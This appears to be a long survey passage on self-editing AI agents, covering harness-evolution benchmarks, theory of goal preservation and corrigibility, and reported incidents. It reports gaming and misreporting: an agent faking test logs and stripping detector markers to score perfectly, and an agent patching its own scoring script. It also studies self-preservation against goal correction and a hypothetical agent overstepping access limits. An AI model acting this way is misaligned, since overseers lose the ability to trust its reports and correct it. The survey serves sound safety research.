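One of the best prompts for the lying puzzles came from a false diagnosis. In these puzzles, it is occasionally impossible to tell whether a character is lying, and the right answer is then "unknown". The model gave that answer far too often. A second model, acting as critic, wrongly claimed that one such puzzle had a definite solution, and the advice that followed was that these puzzles always have one. The new prompt included an instruction never to accept "unknown" too early. Overall accuracy rose because "unknown" was usually wrong, but the model got worse at the puzzles where "unknown" was right.

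### Is it the edit or the extra attempts?

Editing a harness takes many attempts at the same tasks, and extra attempts raise scores even without edits. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each method five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table shows averages across Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

| Method | Without tests, final answer correct | With tests, solved at least once |
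|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Editing one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Editing a harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In both columns, trying again did better than editing a shared harness. Even a shared harness edited with the help of the tests raised the success rate of a single attempt to only 69.7%, about two points above the starting harness, so most of the apparent gain came from having five attempts.

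An edited harness could also help with later tasks that have no tests, an advantage the table leaves out. To test this, Wang, Zhu and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tried it on another 34. The average score was 63.2% before and after. Self-Harness reported held-out gains of 14 to 21 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, but it used its held-out tasks to choose between edits and mostly worked with weaker models. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) also gave its methods equal budgets, on ALFWorld's household tasks, and found no significant difference between structured harness editing (65.7%), prompt editing (64.2%) and no editing (64.2%).

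Editing worked much better on long games with unfamiliar rules. On 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to discover the goal by acting, Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared repeated attempts in a fixed harness with attempts in which the agent could edit its memory, skills and tools. The score measures how efficiently an agent completes each game compared with a human. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with the fixed harness and 77.5 with the editable one, and GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Some of the new tools compared successive screens or kept a map of the game's states. These games give detailed feedback and leave a lot of room for improvement, while on Terminal-Bench a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks the models can solve. But each harness was tailored to one game, so the result doesn't show that the edits would help elsewhere.

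### Sound edits that the agent never uses

An edit can contain the right fix and still fail because the agent ignores it. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* found that strong and weak editors produced similar gains, and it also measured how well different agents used the edits.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 left out a required data filter and got a partial score. Lin, Wu and colleagues gave it a skill file written either by Opus itself or by the far smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The two files described essentially the same steps, and Opus solved the task with either one.

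Weaker agents often failed to use such advice. On SkillsBench, a set of tasks for agents with skill files, Qwen3-32B loaded at least one skill in 25% of its attempts and followed the skill in 14% of those, as judged by another model. It loaded and followed a skill in about 4% of all attempts, compared with 72% for Opus. In one case it identified the right skill but put the request to load it inside a longer command, where the software didn't recognise it. Its adherence to instructions also fell during a task, from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end on a scale from 0 to 1, while Opus went from 0.89 to 0.80.

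On SWE-bench, agents with mid-range starting scores gained the most. Edits added 4.4 points for Qwen3-32B, which started at 3.6%, and 19.3 points for the larger Qwen3-235B, which started at 20.7%. Opus started at 74.2% and gained 2.6 points. Lin, Wu and colleagues describe this as a general pattern, but on SkillsBench Qwen3-235B gained just 1.1 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 15.1. Each gain is the best result from three editors, which slightly exaggerates it.

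### When the choice of editor matters

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) found much larger differences between editors. Nine models each edited a harness for the same agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash, using 160 tasks, and the researchers tested the edited harnesses on 448 others. The starting harness scored 29.7. Gemma 4 31B's edits added 6.2 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's added 16.6, which brought the agent close to the 47.5 scored by a set of harnesses built by people.

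Lin, Wu and colleagues mostly limited their editors to written instructions. In this study, the editors could write any code, and the starting harness had no web search tool. With GPT-5.6 Sol as editor, scores rose from 11.7 to 44.5 on search tasks but only from 38.4 to 41.6 on office tasks. Strong editors seem to differ from weak ones more in their ability to build a working search tool than in their ability to write advice.

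Huang and colleagues chose tasks on which a better harness had already made a difference. That choice suits a comparison of editors, but it also means these gains overstate what editing would add on ordinary tasks. They ran every experiment only once, so GPT-5.6 Sol's half-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8 means little.

According to Huang and colleagues, even the best editor, GPT-5.6 Sol, diagnosed failures poorly. It reacted to overall scores instead of working out the causes from the logs. When a change helped one type of task and hurt another, it gave each type its own prompts and tools rather than looking for a mechanism that served both. Several editors found good harnesses early and then made them worse. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in agents tested on a benchmark based on trading data. The agents wrote edits that would have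 brought substantial held-out gains but did not reliably select them.

### Do edited systems make better edits?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues treat the Darwin Gödel Machine's better coding scores as evidence that it also gets better at editing itself. However, gains could accumulate over many rounds even if the system became no better at editing. Recursive self-improvement requires the editing itself to improve.

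In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested whether gains from repeated edits accumulate. They used three methods to edit an agent based on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, then to edit it again after adding 10 more tasks. GPT-5.5 proposed the edits in both rounds, so the editor itself could not improve.

| Method | First 12 tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 2 |
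|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do. The researchers conclude that gains accumulated only when the search included this kind of control. They work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL, and the numbers are very small. Each agent made 44 attempts, two at each of 22 tasks. RELAI-VCL gained two successes in the second round, and GEPA fell below the unedited agent after the first round by one success. GEPA's prompt is better evidence that it had overfitted, because it grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195, with lessons named after individual tasks.

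Rong He found no sign in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs that the average effect of an edit grew with the skill of the agent that made it, and the effect shrank as the run went on. But how often an edit left a working agent depended on which agent made it. On SWE-bench, when agents edited themselves, 49% of attempts left a working agent, and the share rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. When the original agent edited all its descendants, the share fell from 42% to 23%, presumably because their code looked less and less like its own.

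Self-editing therefore gave the selection process more candidates to choose from, which could explain at least part of its 11-point lead over the version with a fixed editor. This benefit is limited because the share of working agents can grow from 43% by a factor of at most about 2.3.

An agent's score may be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang, Piękos and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore uses a measure called clade-level metaproductivity, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains as combining the results of all an agent's descendants. A clade is an ancestor together with everything descended from it. Suppose agent A solves 50% of tasks but its descendants average 40%, while agent B solves 45% and its descendants average 55%. A search based only on the agents' own scores would tend to edit A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine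 would usually edit B.

Because the machine has to estimate these rates from few results, it represents each clade's success rate as a range of plausible values, draws a value at random from each range, and expands the agent whose clade has the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw, which lets the machine gather more results from it. The machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. A real system has only an estimate, and a clade's success may come from lucky edits as well as good editing.

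Choosing better parent agents doesn't improve the diagnosis behind each edit. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that these systems usually base an edit on one agent's attempt at one task. Its method compares results across several tasks and agents before editing. This is a sensible remedy if the Darwin Gödel Machine had trouble because one failure gave too little evidence, though a higher score alone would not confirm that explanation.

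The strongest evidence for better editing is still the transfer experiment by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in which meta agents from earlier Hyperagents runs improved a mathematics grader much faster than the original meta agent did. STOP, a 2024 system that repeatedly ran a code-improving program on the program's own code, suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the underlying model. *Dalek* (2026) reports that average performance rose over the rounds when GPT-4 ran the program and fell when weaker models did.

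## Would a self-editing system keep the goals its designers intended?

A system could become very good at repairing its own failures and still drift from what its designers wanted. It could also keep its original goal even though that goal poorly described what they wanted. Theorists have mostly worked on the first problem, and some of their solutions make the second worse.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

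Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system will try to protect its goal from change. The argument assumes an agent that chooses whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal, including changes to its own software. If a change would make later versions of the agent pursue something else, the current goal would probably go unmet. Keeping the goal therefore scores higher in the agent's own calculations, which gives it a reason to reject the change, whatever the goal is.

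Omohundro's talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist turns into a book-burning one. The altered agent would work against everything the original valued. Omohundro expects agents to guard against this by writing their goals down as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. An agent with inconsistent preferences can waste its resources. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it could travel in circles forever.

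Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's utility might depend on the contents of its stored utility function, so that it can score well by altering the function. If the function takes up a lot of memory, the agent might delete parts that it never expects to use. An agent might also add a desire for revenge to its goals and show this to its rivals, because a credible threat can deter them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a more cooperative version, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts and others become more willing to deal with it. Omohundro considers the first two cases unlikely, but the third could matter for any agent that negotiates.

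According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), we could predict some of a minimally rational agent's intermediate goals without knowing anything about its final goals. By default, these intermediate goals would include preventing others from tampering with its final goals.

### A faithful agent with the wrong goal

Nothing in this argument requires the goal to be a good one. An agent that protects its goal also protects any mistake in it.

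Suppose a company wants an agent to solve customers' problems, but its engineers write the goal as "close as many support tickets as possible". In this invented example, the agent receives 1,000 tickets a week and edits itself three times.

| Version | Tickets closed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 600 | 540 |
| Closes any ticket after a day without a reply | 760 | 540 |
| Also stops reading replies to closed tickets | 850 | 500 |
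| Also answers hard questions with a standard article | 980 | 410 |

Each edit follows from a correct diagnosis. Tickets did stay open because customers were slow to reply, and hard questions did take up time that the agent could have spent closing easy ones. Each edit also achieves its objective, and an acceptance rule that counts closed tickets would approve all three. The agent's goal never changes, but the engineers specified the wrong goal, and each edit makes the agent better at pursuing it.

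Suppose the engineers notice and offer to replace the goal with "solve customers' problems". The agent predicts that it would then close about 600 tickets a week instead of 980. That is a large loss by its current goal, so an agent of the kind Omohundro describes would try to avoid the correction.

Real agents may not be so single-minded. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume an optimizer with one overriding goal, whereas evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function. It adds that AI systems learn from texts expressing many different human goals and values. A language model in the support job might well understand that customers want their problems solved, and refuse to ignore their replies.

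This objection weakens the prediction that the agent will resist its engineers. It does less to rule out the decline shown in the table, because a rule for accepting edits can have the same effect as a single-minded goal. If the system keeps whichever edits close the most tickets, it will come to favour closing tickets even if no model inside it has that goal.

### Three ways to value a change of goal

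Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) express Omohundro's argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and find that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. At each step in their model, the agent acts on the world and chooses either the utility function or the policy (the rule that selects actions) that its next version will use.

Let u₁ be the agent's current utility function, u₂ the one it installs at step 1, and so on. Let h₁ be everything that has happened up to the end of step 1, h₂ everything up to the end of step 2, and so on. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. E means the expected value. The three agents maximize different totals:

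hedonistic: E[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …]

ignorant: E[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …], if the current policy chooses every later action

realistic: E[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …], if each later version's policy chooses its own actions

The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent uses its current utility function but predicts its future actions as if no modification could affect them. The realistic agent also uses its current utility function but accounts for how a modified version of itself would behave.

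Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, so the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the agent expects to average 0.6 per step. Suppose also that a version with the new function, which scores 1 for any move, would play badly and average 0.1 by the original function.

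| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent always has a reason to switch, because a function that always returns 1 gives the highest possible total. In the worst case, its only remaining goal is to survive and keep receiving that score, and people may find it hard to stop. The ignorant agent doesn't seek such a change but has no reason to avoid it, so it could damage itself by accident. A Mars rover with this flaw might drive into a rock and wreck its computer because it didn't predict how the damage would affect its later decisions.

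The realistic agent is safe from both problems. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally, as judged by u₁, in all the situations it reaches. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would act worse, by u₁, after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation some probability, so installing that policy must have a lower expected value than keeping the old one, and an optimal agent won't install it. The agent can still make useful changes, such as speeding up its code.

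Both parts of the realistic calculation are necessary. An agent would still switch to the easy goal if it foresaw its modifications but judged them by its future function. If it used its current function but didn't foresee the effects, it could make a harmful change by accident.

The theorem's guarantee for a realistic agent assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it and how. It also covers only changes to the agent itself, so the chess agent might leave its utility function alone and hack the chess program to report wins. An agent that protects u₁ might also stop exploring its environment, because exploration usually lowers utility in the short term.

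A harness editor can make a version of the hedonistic mistake even without a utility function, by loosening a test and then using the loosened test to judge that edit. Running the old tests on the new version avoids this and corresponds to the realistic calculation. But an editor that requires every edit to pass the old tests can't make a repair when those tests are out of date.

### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

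Omohundro's argument implies that a rational agent will normally make the realistic calculation. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies this, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal when it stops acting on it.

Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal-preserve" button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, she paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and stops on the second. She isn't failing to pursue her goal on the second day, because she no longer has it.

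In the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replies that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent one. This seems right if her goal is for the wall to end up blue. In the notation above, her current utility function assigns 1 to pressing the button and 0 to not pressing it.

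One of the paper's authors suggests, however, that an agent might use its current goal to look ahead and still consider a failure irrelevant if it happens after that goal is gone. Nothing in the definition of a goal seems to rule out such an agent, so it matters which kind developers are likely to build. Another participant in the discussion expects agents that preserve their goals, because humans roughly do this and current AI systems seem to do so somewhat. The author finds this plausible but notes that it requires more assumptions than Omohundro's argument, which is supposed to cover any rational agent.

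### Small mistakes that grow

The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' theorem never chooses anything but the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the guarantee fails for an agent that is only slightly worse at choosing. They define an ε-optimizer as an agent whose choices bring an expected total within ε of the best possible. By step t, self-modification can have made the agent so much worse that its expected loss from then on is as high as

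min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is the highest total that an agent can lose. The first term comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)δ in the agent's calculation at step 1. An agent that tolerates a loss of ε at step 1 will therefore tolerate a loss of ε/γ^(t−1) at step t, and this amount grows exponentially with t.

Suppose γ is 0.99, so the highest possible total is 100, and ε is 0.01. The loss could reach 1 by about step 460 and 100 by about step 920. An agent that discounts the future more heavily can deteriorate sooner. With γ at 0.9, the highest total is 10, and the agent could lose all of it by about step 67. For example, a support agent might install a version that works faster this month but breaks down next year, because it gives next year very little weight.

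The total loss, measured from the start and discounted as the agent discounts it, never exceeds ε. The result matters to people who care more about later performance than the agent does. Tětek and colleagues think this difference will be common, because designers may use discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

Self-modification may be less responsible for the failure than the result suggests. Tětek and colleagues compare these agents with agents that can't modify themselves and that stay within ε of the best total. But a fixed policy can also choose well for 900 steps and badly afterwards, and its discounted loss, measured from the start, is just as small. The comparison therefore depends on assuming that the fixed agent stays within ε at every later step, while checking the self-modifying agent only at the start.

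Limited knowledge has a different effect. If an agent always chooses the action it judges best, but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs and whether or not it modifies itself. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and an ε of 0.01, that is 2 out of 100. The agent never replaces its almost correct goal with a worse one, because it would also judge the replacement to be worse.

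A loss that doesn't grow can still be large from the start. If the agent's beliefs about what it will observe next are wrong by up to ε, the limit on the loss is 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). With the same numbers, that is 99.5 out of 100. Tětek and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is at least half this limit. The result also doesn't protect the company with the support agent, because closing a ticket without solving the problem might score 1 by the agent's goal and 0 by the company's. In that case ε is 1, and the limit is higher than the total available.

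These results rest on strong assumptions. The agent can make any modification at any time, its utility function neither rewards nor punishes modification as such, and nobody ever corrects it. The bounds describe the worst case but not how likely it is.

Systems that edit themselves by trial only partly fit this model. Self-Harness can change only one configuration file, and its engineers can restore an earlier version. Tětek and colleagues reply that a system's limited ability to modify itself might become nearly unlimited over a long time. This is more plausible for a system that can rewrite all its code.

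A system that edits by trial also judges an edit by its current score on a set of tasks, not by a discounted forecast. Because it measures its performance repeatedly, hidden exponential decay is less likely in anything the tests cover. Small losses can still add up unless the system compares each new version with the best earlier one, as RRSI does. Repeated testing does not limit decay in qualities that no test measures, such as whether customers trust the agent's answers.

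### Trusting a successor one cannot predict

The realistic agent needs to know how its later versions will behave. But it can't predict every action of a smarter version, because an agent that could would already be as smart. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle, according to *New report* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they understood how it searched for them, which gave them good reason to believe it was trying to win. A self-modifying agent needs a similarly abstract reason to trust its successor.

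Proof seems an obvious source of such reasons. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied "tiling" agents, which build successors that follow the same rules, much as one tile repeats across a floor. They found that a theorem of the logician Martin Löb stands in the way. The argument goes like this:

1. A parent agent takes an action only if its formal system, T, proves that the action is safe.
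2. The parent considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. It can't predict the successor's actions, but it can prove that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe.
3. To conclude that those actions really will be safe, the parent needs T to contain a further principle: whenever T proves an action safe, the action is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S.
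5. Let S be "deleting the customer database is safe". If T contained the principle for every action, T would prove S, along with the safety of every other action.

T would then be useless for telling safe actions from dangerous ones. A reliable T can't contain the principle, so the parent can't approve the successor in this way, even though the successor reasons exactly as it does. The parent could approve a successor with a weaker system that T can prove reliable. But that successor could approve only an even weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the last. Researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle.

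Few people expect real agents to act only on proofs, and Fallenstein and Soares also think it unlikely. They defend the work by arguing that proof was the best formal model available of abstract reasoning about a successor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013. This alone doesn't show that such an agent will trust its successors, so they try to prove that it will.

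Updateless decision theory tells an agent to choose the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its results depend only on its behaviour and not on how it thinks. The proof is short but has little bearing on trust, because the agent makes only one decision and has no separate successor to trust.

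A more realistic version chooses its response to each situation separately, and it can have good reason to modify itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that its other choice is red is above two-thirds, red has the higher expected payment. An agent that foresaw this would benefit from changing how it makes decisions, though its goal of earning money would stay the same.

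Demski and colleagues prove that the second kind of agent also has no strict preference for self-modification, but they need to rule out such coordination problems and assume that each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation. They also assume that the agent knows how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, like a chess player who can state the value of the next move before finding it. They describe these restrictions as severe. The result shows that an agent could trust successors whose actions it can't predict, but it doesn't show that any practical agent would.

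Designers might avoid some of the difficulty by keeping part of the system fixed. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about tiling research, asks whether the Löbian obstacle matters much if the learning algorithm stays fixed while what it learns becomes very capable. Most current systems have a fixed part, such as the evaluation in the main Hyperagents experiments.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) requires a proof for each change instead of a general reason to trust the successor. A language model or a person proposes a change with a proof, and a small trusted program checks the proof before the system adopts the change. In Amin's example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and a change may add new meanings but must preserve the old ones. The checker accepted a change that made the previously meaningless expression (2 3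 4) multiply its numbers and return 24. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result, because 1 + 2 would no longer equal 3.

Every later change must also come with a proof, so the checker never has to predict what a later version will do. But the proofs guarantee only the property that the designers wrote down. Amin's property is precise because old programs have exact meanings, whereas nobody has written a comparable definition of a solved customer problem.

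### Letting goals change slowly

If designers can't state the right goal at the start, they may want the system to refine it. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes giving a system metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change. A stability metagoal steers the system toward goals that stay roughly constant as it modifies itself, while a metagoal of moderated evolution lets the goals change but limits the pace.

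Goertzel prefers this to fixed code and external guards. He argues that a system with some fixed and some flexible parts will often use the flexible ones to get around the fixed ones, and that it might persuade or bribe people to change the rest. Omohundro similarly argues that a capable system will treat any barrier to self-modification as a problem to solve. Goertzel adds that human values are ambiguous and keep changing, so a precise copy of them at one moment may not be coherent.

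The mathematics of the stability metagoals comes from the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the rule that turns a system's current state into its next one, and let d measure the distance between two states. If there is a number c below 1 such that

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

for all states x and y, then repeated use of F leads to a single fixed point, wherever the system starts. Goertzel applies this to probability distributions over a system's states, but one number is enough to show the idea. Let w be the weight that the support agent gives to solving problems, with the rest going to closing tickets, and suppose each round of self-modification changes w to 0.8w + 0.1. An agent that starts with w = 0.9 moves to 0.82, and one that starts with 0.1 moves to 0.18. Both end up at 0.5.

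The fixed point depends on the rule and may not match what the designers want. If the rule were 0.8w, the weight on solving problems would shrink towards zero, and the agent's goals would stop changing once closing tickets was the only one left. Limiting the pace of change doesn't prevent this. An agent that reduced the weight by only 1% each round would have 37% of it left after 100 rounds. Slow change gives people time to notice and object, but that helps only if the agent lets them act.

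Goertzel objects to fixed parts, but a flexible system might edit its metagoals too. Some of his versions explicitly let the metagoal change gradually, along with the measure of what counts as gradual. He presents the proofs as sketches and doesn't expect absolute guarantees, only a strong bias toward the guidelines that people set. He also suggests letting goals evolve when the system understands the situation well and keeping them fixed when it is too uncertain.

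### Accepting correction

Corrigibility means that an AI system accepts correction from people. Demski and colleagues describe its central requirement as a lack of interference. When someone comes to modify the system, it shouldn't try to prevent the change, encourage it or manipulate the person in any other way.

This conflicts with what makes the realistic agent safe. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent will resist if its designers specify u₁ incorrectly and later want to change it. Their theorem covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, but the same calculation applies when someone else proposes the change, because a successor with a different goal will usually do worse by the standard of u₁.

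Rewarding the agent for accepting correction is hard to get right. The support agent expects to close 980 tickets a week without the correction and 600 with it, so only a bonus worth exactly 380 tickets would make it indifferent. A smaller bonus would leave it with a reason to resist, and a larger one would give it a reason to provoke a correction by misbehaving. The right amount would also change whenever the agent's forecasts did. In the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one participant says that researchers have not yet found a satisfactory formal description of an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals.

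Another approach is to let the agent learn its goal from people. If learning replaces the utility function, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning, since further learning would change its current goal. Designers could instead give it a fixed goal such as "do what the company turns out to want". A correction would then give the agent useful information about its goal without changing it. But the goal would have to be worded carefully, because an agent could satisfy this version by persuading the company to want something easy.

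Resistance to correction is also less certain than the argument implies. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the related claim that agents will resist being switched off because survival helps with almost any goal. An agent may have many goals, and even if survival would help with one of them, we can't predict resistance without knowing how the agent weighs that goal against the others when they conflict. The support agent might care about both closing tickets and following its engineers' instructions, and it could easily put the instructions first.

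That is a good reply to the claim that resistance is inevitable, but it gives designers no guarantee, because a self-editing system might also change how it weighs its goals. An edit that made the agent slower to accept instructions could pass every test that counts closed tickets.

### Where an intention can be lost

All these models concern whether an existing goal survives. A system that edits itself after failures turns its designers' intention into several narrower things, and each step can lose part of that intention. Suppose the company has replaced the support agent's goal with "solve customers' problems", and the agent has accepted the correction.

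The evaluator still needs a definition of failure. If the evaluator in a customer-support system flags only reopened tickets, it will miss customers who received a wrong answer about a refund and gave up, so the system will learn only from customers who write back. An edit that discouraged people from writing back would then appear to reduce failures.

The wording of the update objective also matters. Suppose the reopened tickets show that the agent often gives the wrong deadline for refunds. The objective could be "fewer reopened refund tickets" or "the correct deadline for each product". Making tickets harder to reopen would meet the first objective without correcting any deadlines. A planner that works without the traces, like A-Evolve's, may not detect the difference.

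An agent can choose a poor plan even for a well-worded objective. It could copy today's deadlines into its prompt, which would work until the company changed them. It could avoid stating wrong deadlines by refusing to state any. Or it could look up the deadline for each order, which is what the company wanted.

The edit may also have unintended effects. Suppose the agent builds a tool that looks up deadlines in the company's order system, using a login that also allows changes to orders. The agent now gives correct deadlines, but it can also cancel a customer's order by mistake. A test of its answers about refunds wouldn't reveal this, because answering those questions never requires changing an order.

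## What has gone wrong when systems edited themselves?

The support agent whose refund tool could also cancel orders is invented, but researchers have measured similar problems in real systems. Some edits raised a score without improving what it was meant to measure. Others achieved their purpose but made the system less safe. In some systems, safety declined over many small changes, none of which looked harmful by itself.

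### A perfect score for hiding the problem

The model behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agents sometimes wrote as if it had used a tool when it had not. Sakana AI describes a case in which the model wrote a log showing every software test passing, though none had been run. The log stayed in the agent's working record, so the model later treated it as evidence that its code worked.

The researchers asked the machine to fix this. They added markers to the agent's records of genuine tool use so that a detector could recognise imitations. On each of three programming tasks, an agent could earn up to one point for not inventing results and up to one more for actually using its tools.

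Over 150 rounds, one line of agents made real progress by learning to remove invented results from its output, and it scored 1.67. Another agent reached the perfect score of 2 after only two edits, but it did so by removing the markers the detector looked for, which left the underlying problem in place. A rule that accepted agents by score would have chosen this agent over the one that made real progress.

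The researchers had told the machine not to change the markers and had hidden the detector's code from it. They found this kind of cheating more often when the agent could see the code. They caught the false success because the machine keeps a human-readable record of every change.

Like the EURISKO rule that added its own name to other rules' discoveries, the edit changed the record behind a score. The agent may have broken the detector by accident while tidying up, since comments in the new code describe a move to a more structured log format. The score would rise equally whether or not the change was deliberate. The experiment used three tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so it shows that such edits happen but not how often. In the machine's main runs, the researchers found only changes aimed at better coding.

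### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting a research agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that the startup Weco AI released in July 2026. It uses an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 to rewrite a research agent running on Gemini 3 Flash. The research agent improves programs, such as ones that train a model to make predictions. It sees a public score for each program it tries, but the system uses private scores on separate data to decide which edits to the research agent to keep.

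In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Of two repeat runs, one kept two rewrites and the other kept four.

Selection exaggerates gains, so the researchers also ran the agents on tests that were not used for selection. In the table, each version number is the step at which that agent appeared. Higher values are better in every row except the last.

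| Test | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests, performance rating | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| Machine-learning competitions, average percentile | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| Machine-learning research code, improvement | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting, gain in skill | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| False speedups of GPU programs | 55% | 39% | 32% | 39% |

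Version 85 clearly improved on the starting agent, but its lead over the engineers' agent on research code is well within the margin of error. The weather result comes from a single task run three times. The accepted edits included a search method that switches between five strategies instead of always refining the best program so far. Other edits stopped the prompts from growing with the history of past attempts, which made a typical prompt 7 to 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for new attempts.

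For the last row, each agent tried to speed up kernels, small programs that run on a GPU, and saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train whole models. They counted a speedup as false if the kernel crashed there or kept less than half of its speedup. For example, a speedup of 40% in isolation that fell to 10% during training would count as false.

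False speedups fell from 21 of 38 cases to 12, although AIDE² never selected for reducing them. The sample is small, and the engineers' agent had only three more false speedups than version 85. The count is also a flawed measure, because an agent that found fewer speedups of any kind would tend to have fewer false ones.

The experiment doesn't establish that hidden scores caused the fall in false speedups. In *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, a Chinese overview of self-improvement research, 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) concludes that hidden tests prevent cheating better than instructions do. AIDE² used both, since the rewrites added a reminder to every code-writing prompt that a private score would decide the result and that general solutions were preferable. Srikanth and colleagues do not identify which rewrites reduced the false speedups. To isolate the effect of hidden scores, they would need to repeat the run using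 public scores for selection.

Another edit changed the evaluation itself. The scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the agent patched it to prevent this. The researchers point out that AIDE² repaired the faulty test instead of exploiting it. However, the repair probably raised the agent's score, so it doesn't tell us what the system would do if an honest repair lowered the score. The repair also shows that the agent's edits could affect a scoring process whose results it could not see.

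The researchers also tested whether the improved agent was better at improving agents. When version 47 did the rewriting, three runs ended with an average private score of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the engineers' agent. They consider this inconclusive. They also find the evolved agents hard to interpret and can't tell which parts improve performance and which are leftovers. An engineer would have the same difficulty finding a harmful edit.

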